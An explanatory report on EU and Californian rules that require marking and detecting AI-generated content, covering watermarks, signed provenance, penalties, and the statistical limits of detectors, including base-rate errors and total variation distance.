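# Laws and policies that depend on detecting AI-generated content

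## What a rule assumes when it relies on detection

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot distinguish from human writing, photographs or recordings. Legislators, online platforms, universities and courts have responded with rules that treat AI-made content differently from other content. Many of these rules are detection-dependent, meaning that nobody can apply or enforce them without first establishing whether AI made the item.

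For *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) searched for US and EU legislation on the subject between January 2022 and January 2025. They found 43 bills and laws, seven of which passed. One of the seven was the EU's AI Act, whose transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Few of the texts explain how to identify AI-generated content. Fourteen call for an invisible mark, but by the researchers' count only two of those, both Californian, acknowledge that someone will need a way to detect it.

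### One image, from generator to complaint

The AI Act defines deep fakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. One example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) is an AI-manipulated picture of two real footballers in front of a building that looks like a stadium. Suppose an advertising agency uses an AI company's image generator to make such a picture for a client.

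The AI company does not need to detect that a file is AI-generated, because its own system produced it. EU law calls this company the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The provider must put a machine-readable mark in the file and supply a way to read the mark, so that other people can later learn that the file is AI-generated.

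The agency also knows that the picture is AI-generated. It is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and for professional purposes, so it must attach a visible notice. A client that ordered an advertisement and left the methods to the agency may not know. A fan who makes the same picture for fun is not a deployer and does not have to attach a notice.

Once the agency uploads the file, the platform hosting it does not know how the image was made. A platform that only hosts other people's content is not a deployer either. But the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation, and it lists prominent marking of fake images as one possible measure. To mark this image, the platform needs a surviving machine-readable mark, an honest statement from the uploader, or software that can detect AI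 generation from the picture alone.

A viewer who sees the picture without a notice could submit it to a detector. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the voluntary rulebook that accompanies the AI Act, has each company supply a tool that checks for its own system's output. A viewer who does not know which generator made the picture will therefore not know which company's tool to try.

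Finally, somebody complains about the picture. If the club objects to the use of its badge, the platform can decide under trademark law without anyone needing to know how the picture was made. The European Commission says explicitly that an AI label should not influence whether content is illegal. But if the complaint is that the agency left off the required notice, it can't be resolved without knowing how the picture was made.

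Four kinds of rule come out of this, according to who must know:

- A provider must mark what its system produces. It knows the origin, and the difficulty lies in getting that knowledge to travel with the file.
- A platform or publisher must label AI-made content. A publisher that used the AI itself knows; a platform has to find out.
- An official or teacher judges a person by whether AI made something, as when a university decides whether a student wrote an essay. The student usually knows the truth, may have reason to deny it, and bears the cost of a mistake.
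- A court decides whether to admit an item as evidence. The two sides may disagree about its origin, and either may be lying.

Honest people can obey a duty to disclose AI-generated content without any detector, and legislators have relied on this. Of the 43 texts that Fábrega and colleagues examined, 26 put the duty on people who use AI tools and 14 put it on providers. Detection becomes necessary when someone does not comply. The researchers could not establish from the texts how authorities would determine a violation, since no existing method identifies AI-generated content with certainty.

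### The means of telling, and whose help they need

An unaided detector judges content from the content's own features, without any mark left by the generator, so it has the great advantage of needing nobody's cooperation. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains that this kind of detection is difficult because developers train generators to produce output that is statistically indistinguishable from human work. The detector must rely on the imperfections of that training, which in effect makes the provider its adversary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the success rate of such tools as limited. In June 2026, Bontcheva and colleagues, who call them forensic detection, judged them too immature to meet the AI Act's quality requirements.

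A watermark is a pattern placed in the content itself, during or after generation, that a matching detector can read. In text it is a slight bias in the choice of words, in images a subtle pattern across the pixels, and in audio a subtle pattern in the sound wave. The detector has nothing to find unless the provider helps add the watermark, and anyone running a downloaded model on their own computer may leave it out.

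A signed provenance record is metadata, or information attached to a file, that states how somebody made or edited the file and carries a cryptographic signature. The main standard is C2PA, which users see as Content Credentials. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, notes that no technology other than C2PA fits the Code's description of signed metadata. Because metadata is easy to strip, the record needs the cooperation of every service that handles the file, as well as whoever makes the generator, camera or editing program. Susser and colleagues point out that a signature should become invalid when someone alters the document, whereas a watermark should still be readable after considerable alteration.

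With fingerprinting or logging, the provider keeps a compact signature or a record of its outputs and compares later content with it, so the content itself needs no embedded mark. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) likens a fingerprint to a hash, a short code computed from a file. The Code suggests logging for text and fingerprints for sound and pictures, but only as a supplement to other marking methods. This approach places a heavy burden on the provider, which must maintain a database, answer queries and protect the privacy of the people whose outputs it has stored.

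A label is a notice that a person can see or hear. It passes on what somebody already knows or has inferred and does not detect anything itself, so it is as reliable as that person's honesty or the tool behind the inference. A machine-readable mark cannot replace a label. The agency in the footballers example is not allowed to rely on the provider's invisible watermark and leave the picture unlabelled, because viewers would need special software to notice the watermark.

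These means also differ in what a positive result establishes. In *SynthID-Image*, an account of Google's image watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) distinguish establishing provenance from detecting AI-generated content. Even a perfect unaided detector would not show which system made an image. A provider's watermark identifies the system, which gives an investigator a lead to follow.

### Made by AI, deceptive, inauthentic

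Most of these rules aim at something other than AI itself. The European Commission, for example, says the transparency duties are meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. "Made by AI" describes the tool used. Content is "deceptive" if it creates a false belief or somebody meant it to, and "inauthentic" if it misrepresents its source or how it was made. The Commission uses authenticity in this sense and distinguishes it from truthfulness, which means getting the facts right.

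When a press photographer uses AI software to remove red-eye and specks of dust from a photograph, AI has altered the file, but nobody is misled and the guidelines require no mark. If the photographer uses the same software to delete a man from the scene, and that changes the picture's meaning, the picture needs a mark. Deleting him by hand in an ordinary editing program would make the picture just as inauthentic without any AI. The AI Act does not cover that version, but the Digital Services Act's wording on fake images covers any tool.

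Legislators have found this boundary hard to draw. Seventeen of the texts that Fábrega and colleagues studied cover any use of AI, often with the phrase "in whole or in part". Phone cameras routinely apply AI enhancement, so these texts, read literally, would cover ordinary snapshots.

A journalist might write an article in Polish and have AI translate it into English. AI produced every English word, but if the translation is faithful, the reporting is still hers and as accurate as the original. The guidelines exempt AI translations from marking, but not AI summaries. An unaided detector cannot apply that exemption because it has only the AI's wording to examine.

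The third case is a real video with a false caption, such as footage of an old flood posted as this morning's. The post is deceptive, but even a perfect AI detector would not flag it, because AI had no part in making it.

Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that the intention to deceive defines disinformation, and that readers cannot judge a text's accuracy from its origin. They add that much work now combines human and AI contributions. For example, an artist may paint over an AI-generated sketch. If the watermark survives, a label credits the whole picture to the model, and if the paint destroys it, the model's contribution goes unlabeled. Germani and Spitale prefer short statements of what AI did and who checked the result, and would keep watermarks for detecting bots, spam and other automated bulk content.

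The argument is conceptual, with no test of how audiences respond, and it works better for prose than for photographs. Readers can check an article's claims regardless of who or what drafted it. But people believe a photograph because they assume it records something that was in front of a camera, so learning that the image of the footballers was generated removes the reason to think they met. Origin also matters for an essay when the examiner wants to know what the student can do. How well "made by AI" serves as a proxy therefore depends on what the rule is meant to protect.

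### Content without a mark

If the viewer does find a detector and it reports no mark on the picture of the footballers, there are several possible explanations. A camera may have taken the picture. It may have come from a generator that adds no marks, perhaps an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The generator may have marked it, but the metadata was lost on upload and somebody removed the watermark. Or the picture may still carry a mark that the detector can't read because it belongs to another company's system. Text may also be unmarked because it is short, since the Code exempts passages of under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from watermarking.

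Unmarked content is thus a third class. Nobody has shown that it is AI-made, or that it is authentic, as an intact signed record from a camera might. According to Susser and colleagues, treating a missing record as grounds for suspicion would require people to attach records to everything, including human work, in a fairly centralised environment where the parties are not trying to defeat one another. Treating unmarked content as real would require every generator to mark its output and every mark to survive.

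Germani and Spitale expect labels to lead audiences to read "unmarked" as "safe". They also describe the reverse, in which someone caught on a genuine recording dismisses it as AI-generated. A mark doesn't always prove that content is AI-generated, because attackers can forge one on human work to discredit it.

A rule with only two outcomes must assign one of them to text whose origin can't be determined, and that choice in practice decides who bears the burden of proof. A university that treats essays with no AI mark as the student's own will miss some cheating, while demanding proof of authorship will burden every honest student who kept no drafts.

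### Error rates and the base rate

Detectors can miss AI-made items and can flag items that AI didn't make. The true positive rate is the share of AI-made items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other items that it flags. A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs to know the chance that the accusation is false. That chance depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all the essays examined that are AI-made.

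Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% checks 1,000 essays. These rates are illustrative, and measured rates vary widely.

| Essays that are AI-made | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 5 | about 1% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 9 | about 9% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 9.9 | about 52% |

Every row assumes the same detector, which flags 90% of AI-made essays and 1% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-made, 99 students are accused and 9 of them are innocent. If only 10 are AI-made, 9 students are correctly accused and about 10 of the other 990 are wrongly accused. In general, with base rate *b*, true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f*, the share of accusations that are false is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*]. This share reaches one half when *b* equals *f*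 / (*t* + *f*), here about 1.1%. When AI-made essays are rarer than that, a detector that is 99% accurate on human writing is still wrong about most of the students it flags.

The teacher does not know the base rate, but a department can estimate it. The flagged share of a large batch should equal *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*), so 99 flags in 1,000 essays point to a base rate of about 10%, and 19 flags to about 1%. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the two error rates, which must be measured on essays like those in the batch. The department can then learn roughly how many students used AI, but not which ones. Susser and colleagues recommend watermarks for much the same purpose, and compare them to wastewater testing, which tracks a disease through a town without diagnosing anyone.

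The most useful improvement to a detector used to accuse individuals is a much lower false positive rate, which providers can help achieve by watermarking their output. A watermark detector can report a p-value, the probability of finding a pattern at least this strong in content that carries no watermark, and its operator can set the threshold in advance. Suppose the threshold flags one unwatermarked essay in 100,000, and the detector catches only half of the AI-made essays. If 10 of 1,000 essays were AI-made, about 0.2% of accusations would be false, compared with 52% for the detector in the table. The detector would miss the other five AI-made essays, leaving the teacher unable to tell them from the 990 that students wrote themselves.

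## The legal duty to mark AI output and supply a detector

A teacher can check an essay for a watermark only if the company behind the AI system adds one and lets other people look for it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to mark what their systems produce and to make the marks detectable. A similar California law covers images, audio and video but not text.

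### What Article 50(2) requires

The duty falls on the provider of any AI system that generates or alters text, images, audio or video, even if the system is free. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission explains that providers outside the EU must also comply if people in the EU use the output. A company that modifies someone else's image generator and offers it under its own name becomes a provider. The guidelines show how the Commission expects national authorities to apply the Act, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

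Under the Act, output must carry a machine-readable mark and be "detectable" as AI-generated. Article 50(2) does not specify who must be able to detect it, but the guidelines require a detector that is open to the people who may come across the content and gives results they can understand. A company that watermarks its images but keeps the detector for its own staff therefore does not comply. People still have to check the content themselves, because the Act requires the information by the time of first exposure at the latest, which the Commission interprets as the moment when someone decides to check.

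The marks and the detector must also be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. For the generated picture of the two footballers, they are effective if the company's detector finds the company's mark, so a viewer can tell that the picture is AI-generated. They are reliable if the detector can tell the company's output from other content under normal conditions, flagging the original file but not a press photograph. They are robust if it can still do this after someone has cropped or compressed the picture, or deliberately attacked the mark. They are interoperable if detection works across different companies' systems, so the viewer does not need to know which generator made the picture.

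None of these definitions contains a number, so a provider cannot tell from them whether its detector complies if it misses 5% of cropped pictures, or 40%. The first three also cover only the provider's own output, so no company has to recognise AI-generated content in general.

The Act exempts standard editing, changes that leave the substance of the input intact, and uses authorised by law to detect or prosecute crime. Under the Commission's guidelines, colourising a black-and-white film or correcting grammar needs no mark, but changing a person's skin colour or rewriting a text so that its style, structure and meaning change does. The guidelines also exclude computer code, single words, messages that only machines read, and technical documents meant for a fixed group of staff. A video game that generates scenery as the player moves may leave it unmarked if marking is not feasible and the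 player knows that AI is being used.

A provider that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, as the makers of the best-known chatbots do, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

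Unlike the teacher, these authorities can test a provider using content whose origin they know. An authority can generate a thousand pictures with the company's system, crop and compress them, and count how many the company's detector still recognises. It then has to decide how many the detector must recognise to pass.

The duty took effect in stages. Under a transitional rule, Article 111(4), providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Tuffarelli and La Porta, 2026). The duty now covers both old and new systems. Nobody has to retroactively mark content generated before August 2026, so a great deal of unmarked AI content will stay in lawful circulation.

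### What the Code asks of providers

The June 2026 Code of Practice sets out specific measures for meeting these general requirements. The European Commission has judged the code adequate, so a company can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. A company that does not sign must show that its own measures are good enough and can expect more requests for information.

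The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that no single marking technique can meet all four requirements for content that might circulate online. Providers that sign must therefore normally apply both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, in case one fails. They must also try to preserve existing marks in files that users upload, and forbid users from removing marks from the output.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says one layer of marking is enough for an AI system sealed inside a physical product, such as a car's navigation system, and for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata and so gets only a watermark. Text below the 200-token threshold, roughly 150 English words, does not need even the watermark. Most product reviews, social media posts and threatening messages are shorter than that, so they can lawfully go unmarked.

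The detector must normally be free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to someone who makes an unusually large number of requests, if running the detector is costly. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free access without limits on volume.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable in one of four ways:

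- A standard interface passes each query to the detector that can answer it.
- A publicly readable signpost in the content tells people which detector to use.
- A group of signatories runs one shared detector, which other companies may join.
- The provider finds another solution that works comparably well.

Any of these would spare fact-checkers from uploading a picture to one company's website after another. But the signpost is another mark that somebody can try to remove, and none of the four helps with a picture from a generator that adds no marks.

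If somebody has stripped the marks from the footballers picture, only a detector that works without marks could still identify it as AI-generated. The Code makes supplying such a detector optional because Bontcheva and colleagues judged these tools too immature. In practice, therefore, a signatory no longer has to detect its own output once the marks are gone.

Access is narrower for text. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code restricts less reliable tools, including watermark detectors for free-form text, to specialists. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which anyone who may come across the content should be able to check it. It keeps an error-prone tool from people who might use its results to accuse someone, but it also means ordinary readers of a suspicious article get little direct benefit from the watermark.

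### Claude's watermark

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has signed the Code. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that models launched since 2 August 2026 add a watermark to their text worldwide. The company has also added it to many older models. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata, but the text detector is in private preview. Regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations can apply for access. The teacher's university might therefore get it, but a student who wants to check an essay before handing it in probably would not.

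If a student writes an essay and asks Claude to correct the grammar, the corrected essay can carry the watermark, although the law exempts this use from marking. The same is true when someone writes a letter in Polish and has Claude translate it. Anthropic therefore describes a positive result as a sign that Claude may have processed the text, and warns that Claude may not be the original author.

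The rules on visible labels draw the line elsewhere again. Whoever publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed the substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility. A spelling check does not count as review. Claude's watermark goes into every text in this table:

| Text from Claude | Does the law require a machine-readable mark? | Does the law require a visible label? |
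|---|---|---|
| News article published without human review | Yes | Yes |
| News article that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for | Yes | No |
| Novel | Yes | No |
| Translation of a private letter | No | No |

An authority that finds the watermark in an unlabelled news article must still find out what the editor did before it can tell whether the publisher has broken the law.

Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, attributes the mismatch to the watermark being built into the model, so that it marks all output, whether the model wrote a full draft or corrected a comma. Anthropic could perhaps switch it off for translations, but then a student could have Claude write an essay in Polish, ask for an English translation and hand in unmarked text. Marking all output prevents this but also marks a good deal of human writing.

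Marking more than the Act requires is lawful, since an exemption only removes the duty. Problems arise when someone treats the watermark as proof that AI wrote the text. A detector that almost never flags unwatermarked text would still flag the honest student's corrected essay, because it carries a watermark. The one-in-100,000 false positive rate in the earlier example covers only essays without a watermark.

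### California's duty, before and after SB 1000

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), known as AB 853, postponed the start of SB 942 from 1 January to August 2026. It also added duties for large platforms, websites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and other recording devices.

The original Act applied to providers whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users and were publicly accessible in California. They had to mark images, video and audio with a "latent disclosure", which people do not readily notice. The mark had to include the names of the provider and the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers also had to offer users an optional visible label and supply a free "AI detection tool". If a company licensed the system and disabled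 its marking, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out.

The European rules resemble California's, and the chairs of the group that drafted the provider half of the EU's Code credit the Californian Act with an "instrumental role" in defining the European rules. The California State Senate quotes their statement in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*.

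SB 1000, which took effect when it became law on 30 September 2026, replaced the "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool". The old tool was never a general AI detector. As TechInformed pointed out before the change, it only had to assess whether the provider's own system had created or altered an item. The shift from detecting AI to verifying marks is therefore smaller than the new name suggests.

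SB 1000, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), keeps that requirement. The tool must let a user assess whether the provider's system created or altered the content, though it may now ignore minor changes such as cropping. Taken alone, this wording is about the content's origin. One could therefore argue that a tool that only reads marks is not enough, because it would miss a picture that came from the system but has lost its mark.

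The surrounding provisions favour a narrower reading, in which the tool only has to read the provider's own marks. The mark must be compatible with the tool, and a provider may send users to a third party's tool instead of building one, as long as it is compatible with the provider's marks. The Act calls the mark a "disclosure", so the name "disclosure verification tool" means a tool for checking marks. The legislature also limited the duty to add marks to what is technically feasible, but put no such limit on the duty to supply the tool. That makes sense if the tool only reads the provider's marks, but would be very harsh if it had to recognise pictures whose marks were gone.

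California's law is therefore better read as requiring a tool that verifies marks, and only those from the provider's own system. SB 942 probably required little more, so the new name mostly describes the existing duty more accurately. A provider still cannot justify failing to supply a tool by arguing that AI detection is difficult.

SB 1000's more important change was to remove the million-user threshold, so a developer with 500 users must now add marks and supply a free tool. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other changes. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label, and they may limit access to the tool to prevent malicious use. Providers who know that a licensee has disabled the marking now have 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, but they have no duty to monitor licensees. The penalty is $5,000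 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year without a tool could cost about $1.8 million. That is far below the EU's maximum penalty for a large company, but it could be much higher than the EU's maximum for a small developer.

### What earlier bills left out

Fábrega and colleagues found their 43 bills and laws by searching EU repositories and three American trackers of AI legislation for terms such as "watermark", "provenance" and "deepfakes". Of these, 32 come from 18 US states, ten are federal bills and one is the EU's AI Act. The researchers added six other policy documents, such as official guidance. Two of them then classified the contents of all 49, including the kinds of mark each allows and who is expected to do the checking. They agreed closely on a sample of 31 before dividing up the rest.

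The bills barely mention detectors, and they use "watermarking" inconsistently. Sometimes the term means an invisible pattern in the content. Elsewhere it also covers visible logos and metadata, or any method of tracking where content came from. This matters because a provider could satisfy a loosely worded bill with metadata that disappears when someone takes a screenshot. Definitions of AI vary as well. Six bills don't define it, and some of the others describe only generative AI.

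The researchers also compared the texts with industry practice. As of September 2025, they knew of only three companies that had deployed invisible watermarks (Google, Meta and Amazon), and only Amazon let the public use its detector. OpenAI had developed a text watermark but decided not to use it, citing concerns that included false positives, easy removal and stigma for people who use AI to write in a non-native language.

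The study's collection of legislation ends on 3 January 2025, before AB 853, the Code, the guidelines and SB 1000. Most of the texts never became law, usually because the legislative session ended first. The study is therefore better evidence of what legislators first overlooked than of current law. The EU and California have since specified what a provider's detector must do and who may use it. But a provider's detector cannot show that an advertising agency used AI if the agency chose a generator that doesn't mark its output. The researchers' question of how authorities would establish a violation is therefore still unanswered when the suspected violator is a user of AI.

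### Does the duty shrink as detection gets harder?

Article 50(2) requires the four qualities only "as far as technically feasible", and California limits its marking duty in a similar way. A possible objection is that these limits will weaken the duty when people most need it, because a better way to remove watermarks would make robust marking less feasible and so reduce what providers have to achieve.

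Suppose, with invented figures, that the best available watermark survives 95% of attempts to remove it, until a new removal program cuts this to 40%. A provider that uses this watermark still complies with the law, but the law now protects viewers much less because most attempts to remove the mark succeed.

The Code's concessions for plain text, short text and unmarked content are already cases like this. IPTC believes no technical solution yet meets all four requirements, according to its account in CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). If so, every provider currently depends on the feasibility limit to some extent.

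The duty will persist for several reasons. The feasibility limit applies to how well the marks and detector work, and as a rule a provider must still have both. (Live video game scenery is an exception, but the player must be told in some other way that it is AI-generated.) The European Commission also treats feasibility as objective, so a provider cannot use a small budget or poor engineering as an excuse. In the example, a company whose watermark survives only 10% of attempts when 40% is achievable would struggle to defend it. Providers must also keep adapting as the technology develops, so a better watermark raises the legal standard for all of them.

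The objection also conflates two ways in which detection can get harder. As generators improve, their unmarked output becomes harder to distinguish from human work. That is a serious problem for detectors that don't rely on marks, but a provider can still mark the output of an excellent generator. Article 50(2) becomes less effective only if methods of removing or avoiding marks improve. The objection is therefore right about robustness, but much weaker against the duty as a whole.

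Another difficulty is that providers help determine what counts as feasible. The Commission defines the state of the art as what the field accepts as good practice, and excludes experimental research. A promising technique that no company adopts may therefore never become good practice, so no company will have to adopt it. Fábrega and colleagues note that marking AI content seems unlikely to serve providers' business interests, and cite a survey in which 30% of ChatGPT users said they would stop using it if OpenAI watermarked its output.

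So far, however, the law seems to be getting more providers to watermark text. Providers had known how to do this for years, but most had no reason to. Less than a year after the researchers could name only three companies with invisible watermarks, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that the company and several other major providers were adopting text watermarks to comply with the AI Act.

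Robustness against deliberate removal is a harder case because the technology itself may be inadequate. An authority that wants to fine a provider for weak marks would have to show that a better technique was available at a proportionate cost, and providers hold much of the relevant knowledge. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. If a removal program defeats the recommended marks in the meantime, a signatory that has followed the Code will probably still be in compliance, even if the picture of the footballers circulates without any mark that its detector can find.

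## Mathematical limits on detecting unmarked content

Once the picture of the footballers has lost its marks, a detector can use only the pixels, just as it can use only the words of an unmarked essay. The more AI-made content overlaps with what people make, the less accurate even the best possible detector can be. Researchers have expressed this limit as an inequality, but they disagree about whether better generators will eventually make detection no better than guessing.

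### Total variation distance

Detection can be treated as deciding which of two probability distributions an essay came from. One gives the probability of each possible essay if a student writes it, and the other gives the probability if an AI system does. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if no essay could come from both.

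Suppose that every essay is plain, polished or ornate, and that a teacher can observe nothing else about it. The figures are invented.

| Style | Share of students' essays | Share of AI-made essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Polished | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Ornate | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

TV is half the sum of the differences, so here it is 30 percentage points, or 0.3. The sum is halved because each distribution totals 100%, so AI's higher shares in some styles are matched by lower shares in others, and the sum counts both. In symbols, TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|, where *P* and *Q* are the two distributions and the sum runs over every possible text *x*.

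If the teacher flags all ornate essays, she catches 50% of the AI-made ones and wrongly flags 20% of the students'. This 30-point gap equals the total variation distance (TV). Flagging polished essays too raises both rates by 30 points, so the gap stays the same. No other rule gives a larger gap, because ornate is the only style that AI produces more often than students do.

Real essays have far more than three styles, but the reasoning is the same. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that the overlap is in the texts, not the detector. A better detector can get closer to the limit but cannot pass it. Perfect detection would require a TV of 1, which means that AI never produces a text a person could have written.

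### The ceiling on every detector

Any detector flags some set of texts. The gap between its true and false positive rates is largest when the set contains exactly those texts that AI is more likely to produce, and it then equals TV. So for every detector:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If TV is 0.1 and a university tolerates a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of AI-made essays. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-made, a detector would catch at most 11 of them and wrongly flag about 9 essays written by students. By the same inequality, the detector in the earlier base-rate table, which caught 90% of AI-made essays with a 1% false positive rate, can exist only if TV is at least 0.89.

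The real limit can be much lower than this ceiling when the false positive rate must be small. In the three-style example, a teacher who accepts a 1% false positive rate could flag only one in 20 ornate essays, picked at random. She would catch 2.5% of the AI-made essays, although the inequality allows 31%.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random AI-made item a higher score than a random human-made one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, derived a ceiling for it:

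AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the inequality above. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate allowed is the false positive rate plus TV, up to 100%. The right-hand side of the formula is the area under the line that plots this maximum against the false positive rate.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI-made items caught at a 1% false positive rate | Lowest average error, if half the items are AI-made |
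|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

When TV is 0.5, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.875 misses at least 49% of AI-made items at a 1% false positive rate. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no university would use to accuse anyone.

The same bounds apply to images. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the extreme case where generated and real images have identical distributions, no detector can be more accurate than one that always guesses the more common kind. If 90% of the images on a site are real, a detector that labels every image real is 90% accurate but detects none of the generated ones.

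### More text and more samples

In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues presented their inequality as an impossibility result for sufficiently good language models. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied within weeks in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They accept the inequality but point out that an investigator often has more than one text. Unless the distributions of human and AI text are identical, small differences between them add up across texts.

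Suppose a phrase appears in 11% of AI-written posts and 1% of human ones, and the posts differ in no other way. TV for one post is 0.1, and a detector that flags the phrase catches 11% of AI-written posts. Over 100 posts, an AI account will use the phrase about 11 times and a human account about once. A rule that flags accounts with five or more uses catches about 99% of the AI accounts and wrongly flags about 0.3% of the human ones.

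In general, the total variation distance (TV) between two collections of *n* independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample. If better generators cut that distance from 0.1 to 0.01, an investigator might need 100 times as many posts. In one of the group's experiments, judging texts in pairs raised a simple classifier's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97, though the texts came from GPT-2, a 2019 model.

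The calculation assumes that the samples are independent draws from the same distribution, and that either a person or an AI system produced all of them. Sentences in an essay aren't independent, since they share a topic and an author. A student who likes the telltale phrase may use it five times in three pages, and the fifth use adds little evidence to the first. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version for dependent text, in which related passages count for less, so the investigator needs more of them, but a teacher with one essay can't get more. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, also contrasts a single student essay with a chatbot or Twitter bot, which investigators can prompt as often as they like.

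An account gives an investigator more evidence than a single post, because its posts cover different days and subjects. The investigator can still misjudge an account whose human owner happens to write like an AI system. A large corpus from many authors mostly avoids this problem. If 1,000 essays come from 1,000 students, one student's habits barely affect the total, which helps a department that only wants to estimate what share of its essays are AI-generated.

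Longer texts are not always easier to classify, either. Extra text cannot make the best possible detector worse, but Schnell points out that the detector's error need not fall to zero as the text gets longer. If AI-made essays differed from students' essays only in the opening paragraph, the remaining pages would not help a detector tell them apart.

A single image is one sample, but a large image contains more evidence than a small one. Aczel and colleagues trained a generator on medical images and tried to detect its output. Most of their detectors did comparatively poorly at 32 × 32 pixels, and all were very accurate at 128 × 128. Across 19 datasets, detection was hardest for very uniform collections, which the generator learned almost perfectly, and for very varied ones, where the variety hid its mistakes. The images were tiny and came from small, purpose-built generators, so the pattern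 may not hold for commercial systems. Still, the resolution results suggest that a platform destroys evidence when it shrinks an image on upload.

### Edited text and unusual writers

The early results compare purely human text with purely AI-generated text. Work from 2025 and 2026 covers the more common case where someone has edited the AI's output.

*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) treats part of an AI-generated text as indistinguishable from human writing. Under its bound, detection is still possible, but a detector needs about four times as much text for the same guarantee if half of the passages are human-like.

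Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they assume a more capable editor. (This is a different Chakraborty.) In their model, each word has a fixed chance of being the editor's choice instead of the AI's, and the editor can take all the preceding text into account. They prove that if that chance is below an exact threshold, detection errors vanish as the text gets longer. At or above the threshold, the editor can make the text statistically identical to that of some human writer, so no amount of text is enough for reliable detection.

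The boundary depends on the human writer the AI most resembles. Suppose the AI picks "crucial" 50% of the time at one point in a sentence, this writer picks it 40% of the time, and the AI is never more than 1.25 times as likely as the writer to choose a given word. If the editor replaces one word in five at random, "crucial" survives 40% of the time, and well-chosen replacements can make the frequencies of the other words match the writer's too. The boundary is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%. If the largest ratio were 2, the boundary would be 50%.

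A student who swaps in synonyms doesn't know these probabilities and would probably have to change much more. But the detector in the proof also has an unrealistic advantage, because its test requires knowing the range of human writers and the share of edited words, information that Li and colleagues acknowledge is generally unavailable. Their practical lesson from the proof is to limit how much any single word can count against the AI verdict, so that a few odd words inserted by an editor don't outweigh the rest.

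Differences among human writers create another limit, even if AI systems never improve. The basic inequality uses one distribution for all human writing, but each student has her own style. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the inequality to each student separately. Suppose that 10% of students write so much like an AI system that TV between their essays and its output is 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI-made essays must then wrongly flag at least 75% of these students' honest essays. The false positive rate across all students is then at least 7.5%, even if the detector never wrongly flags anyone else.

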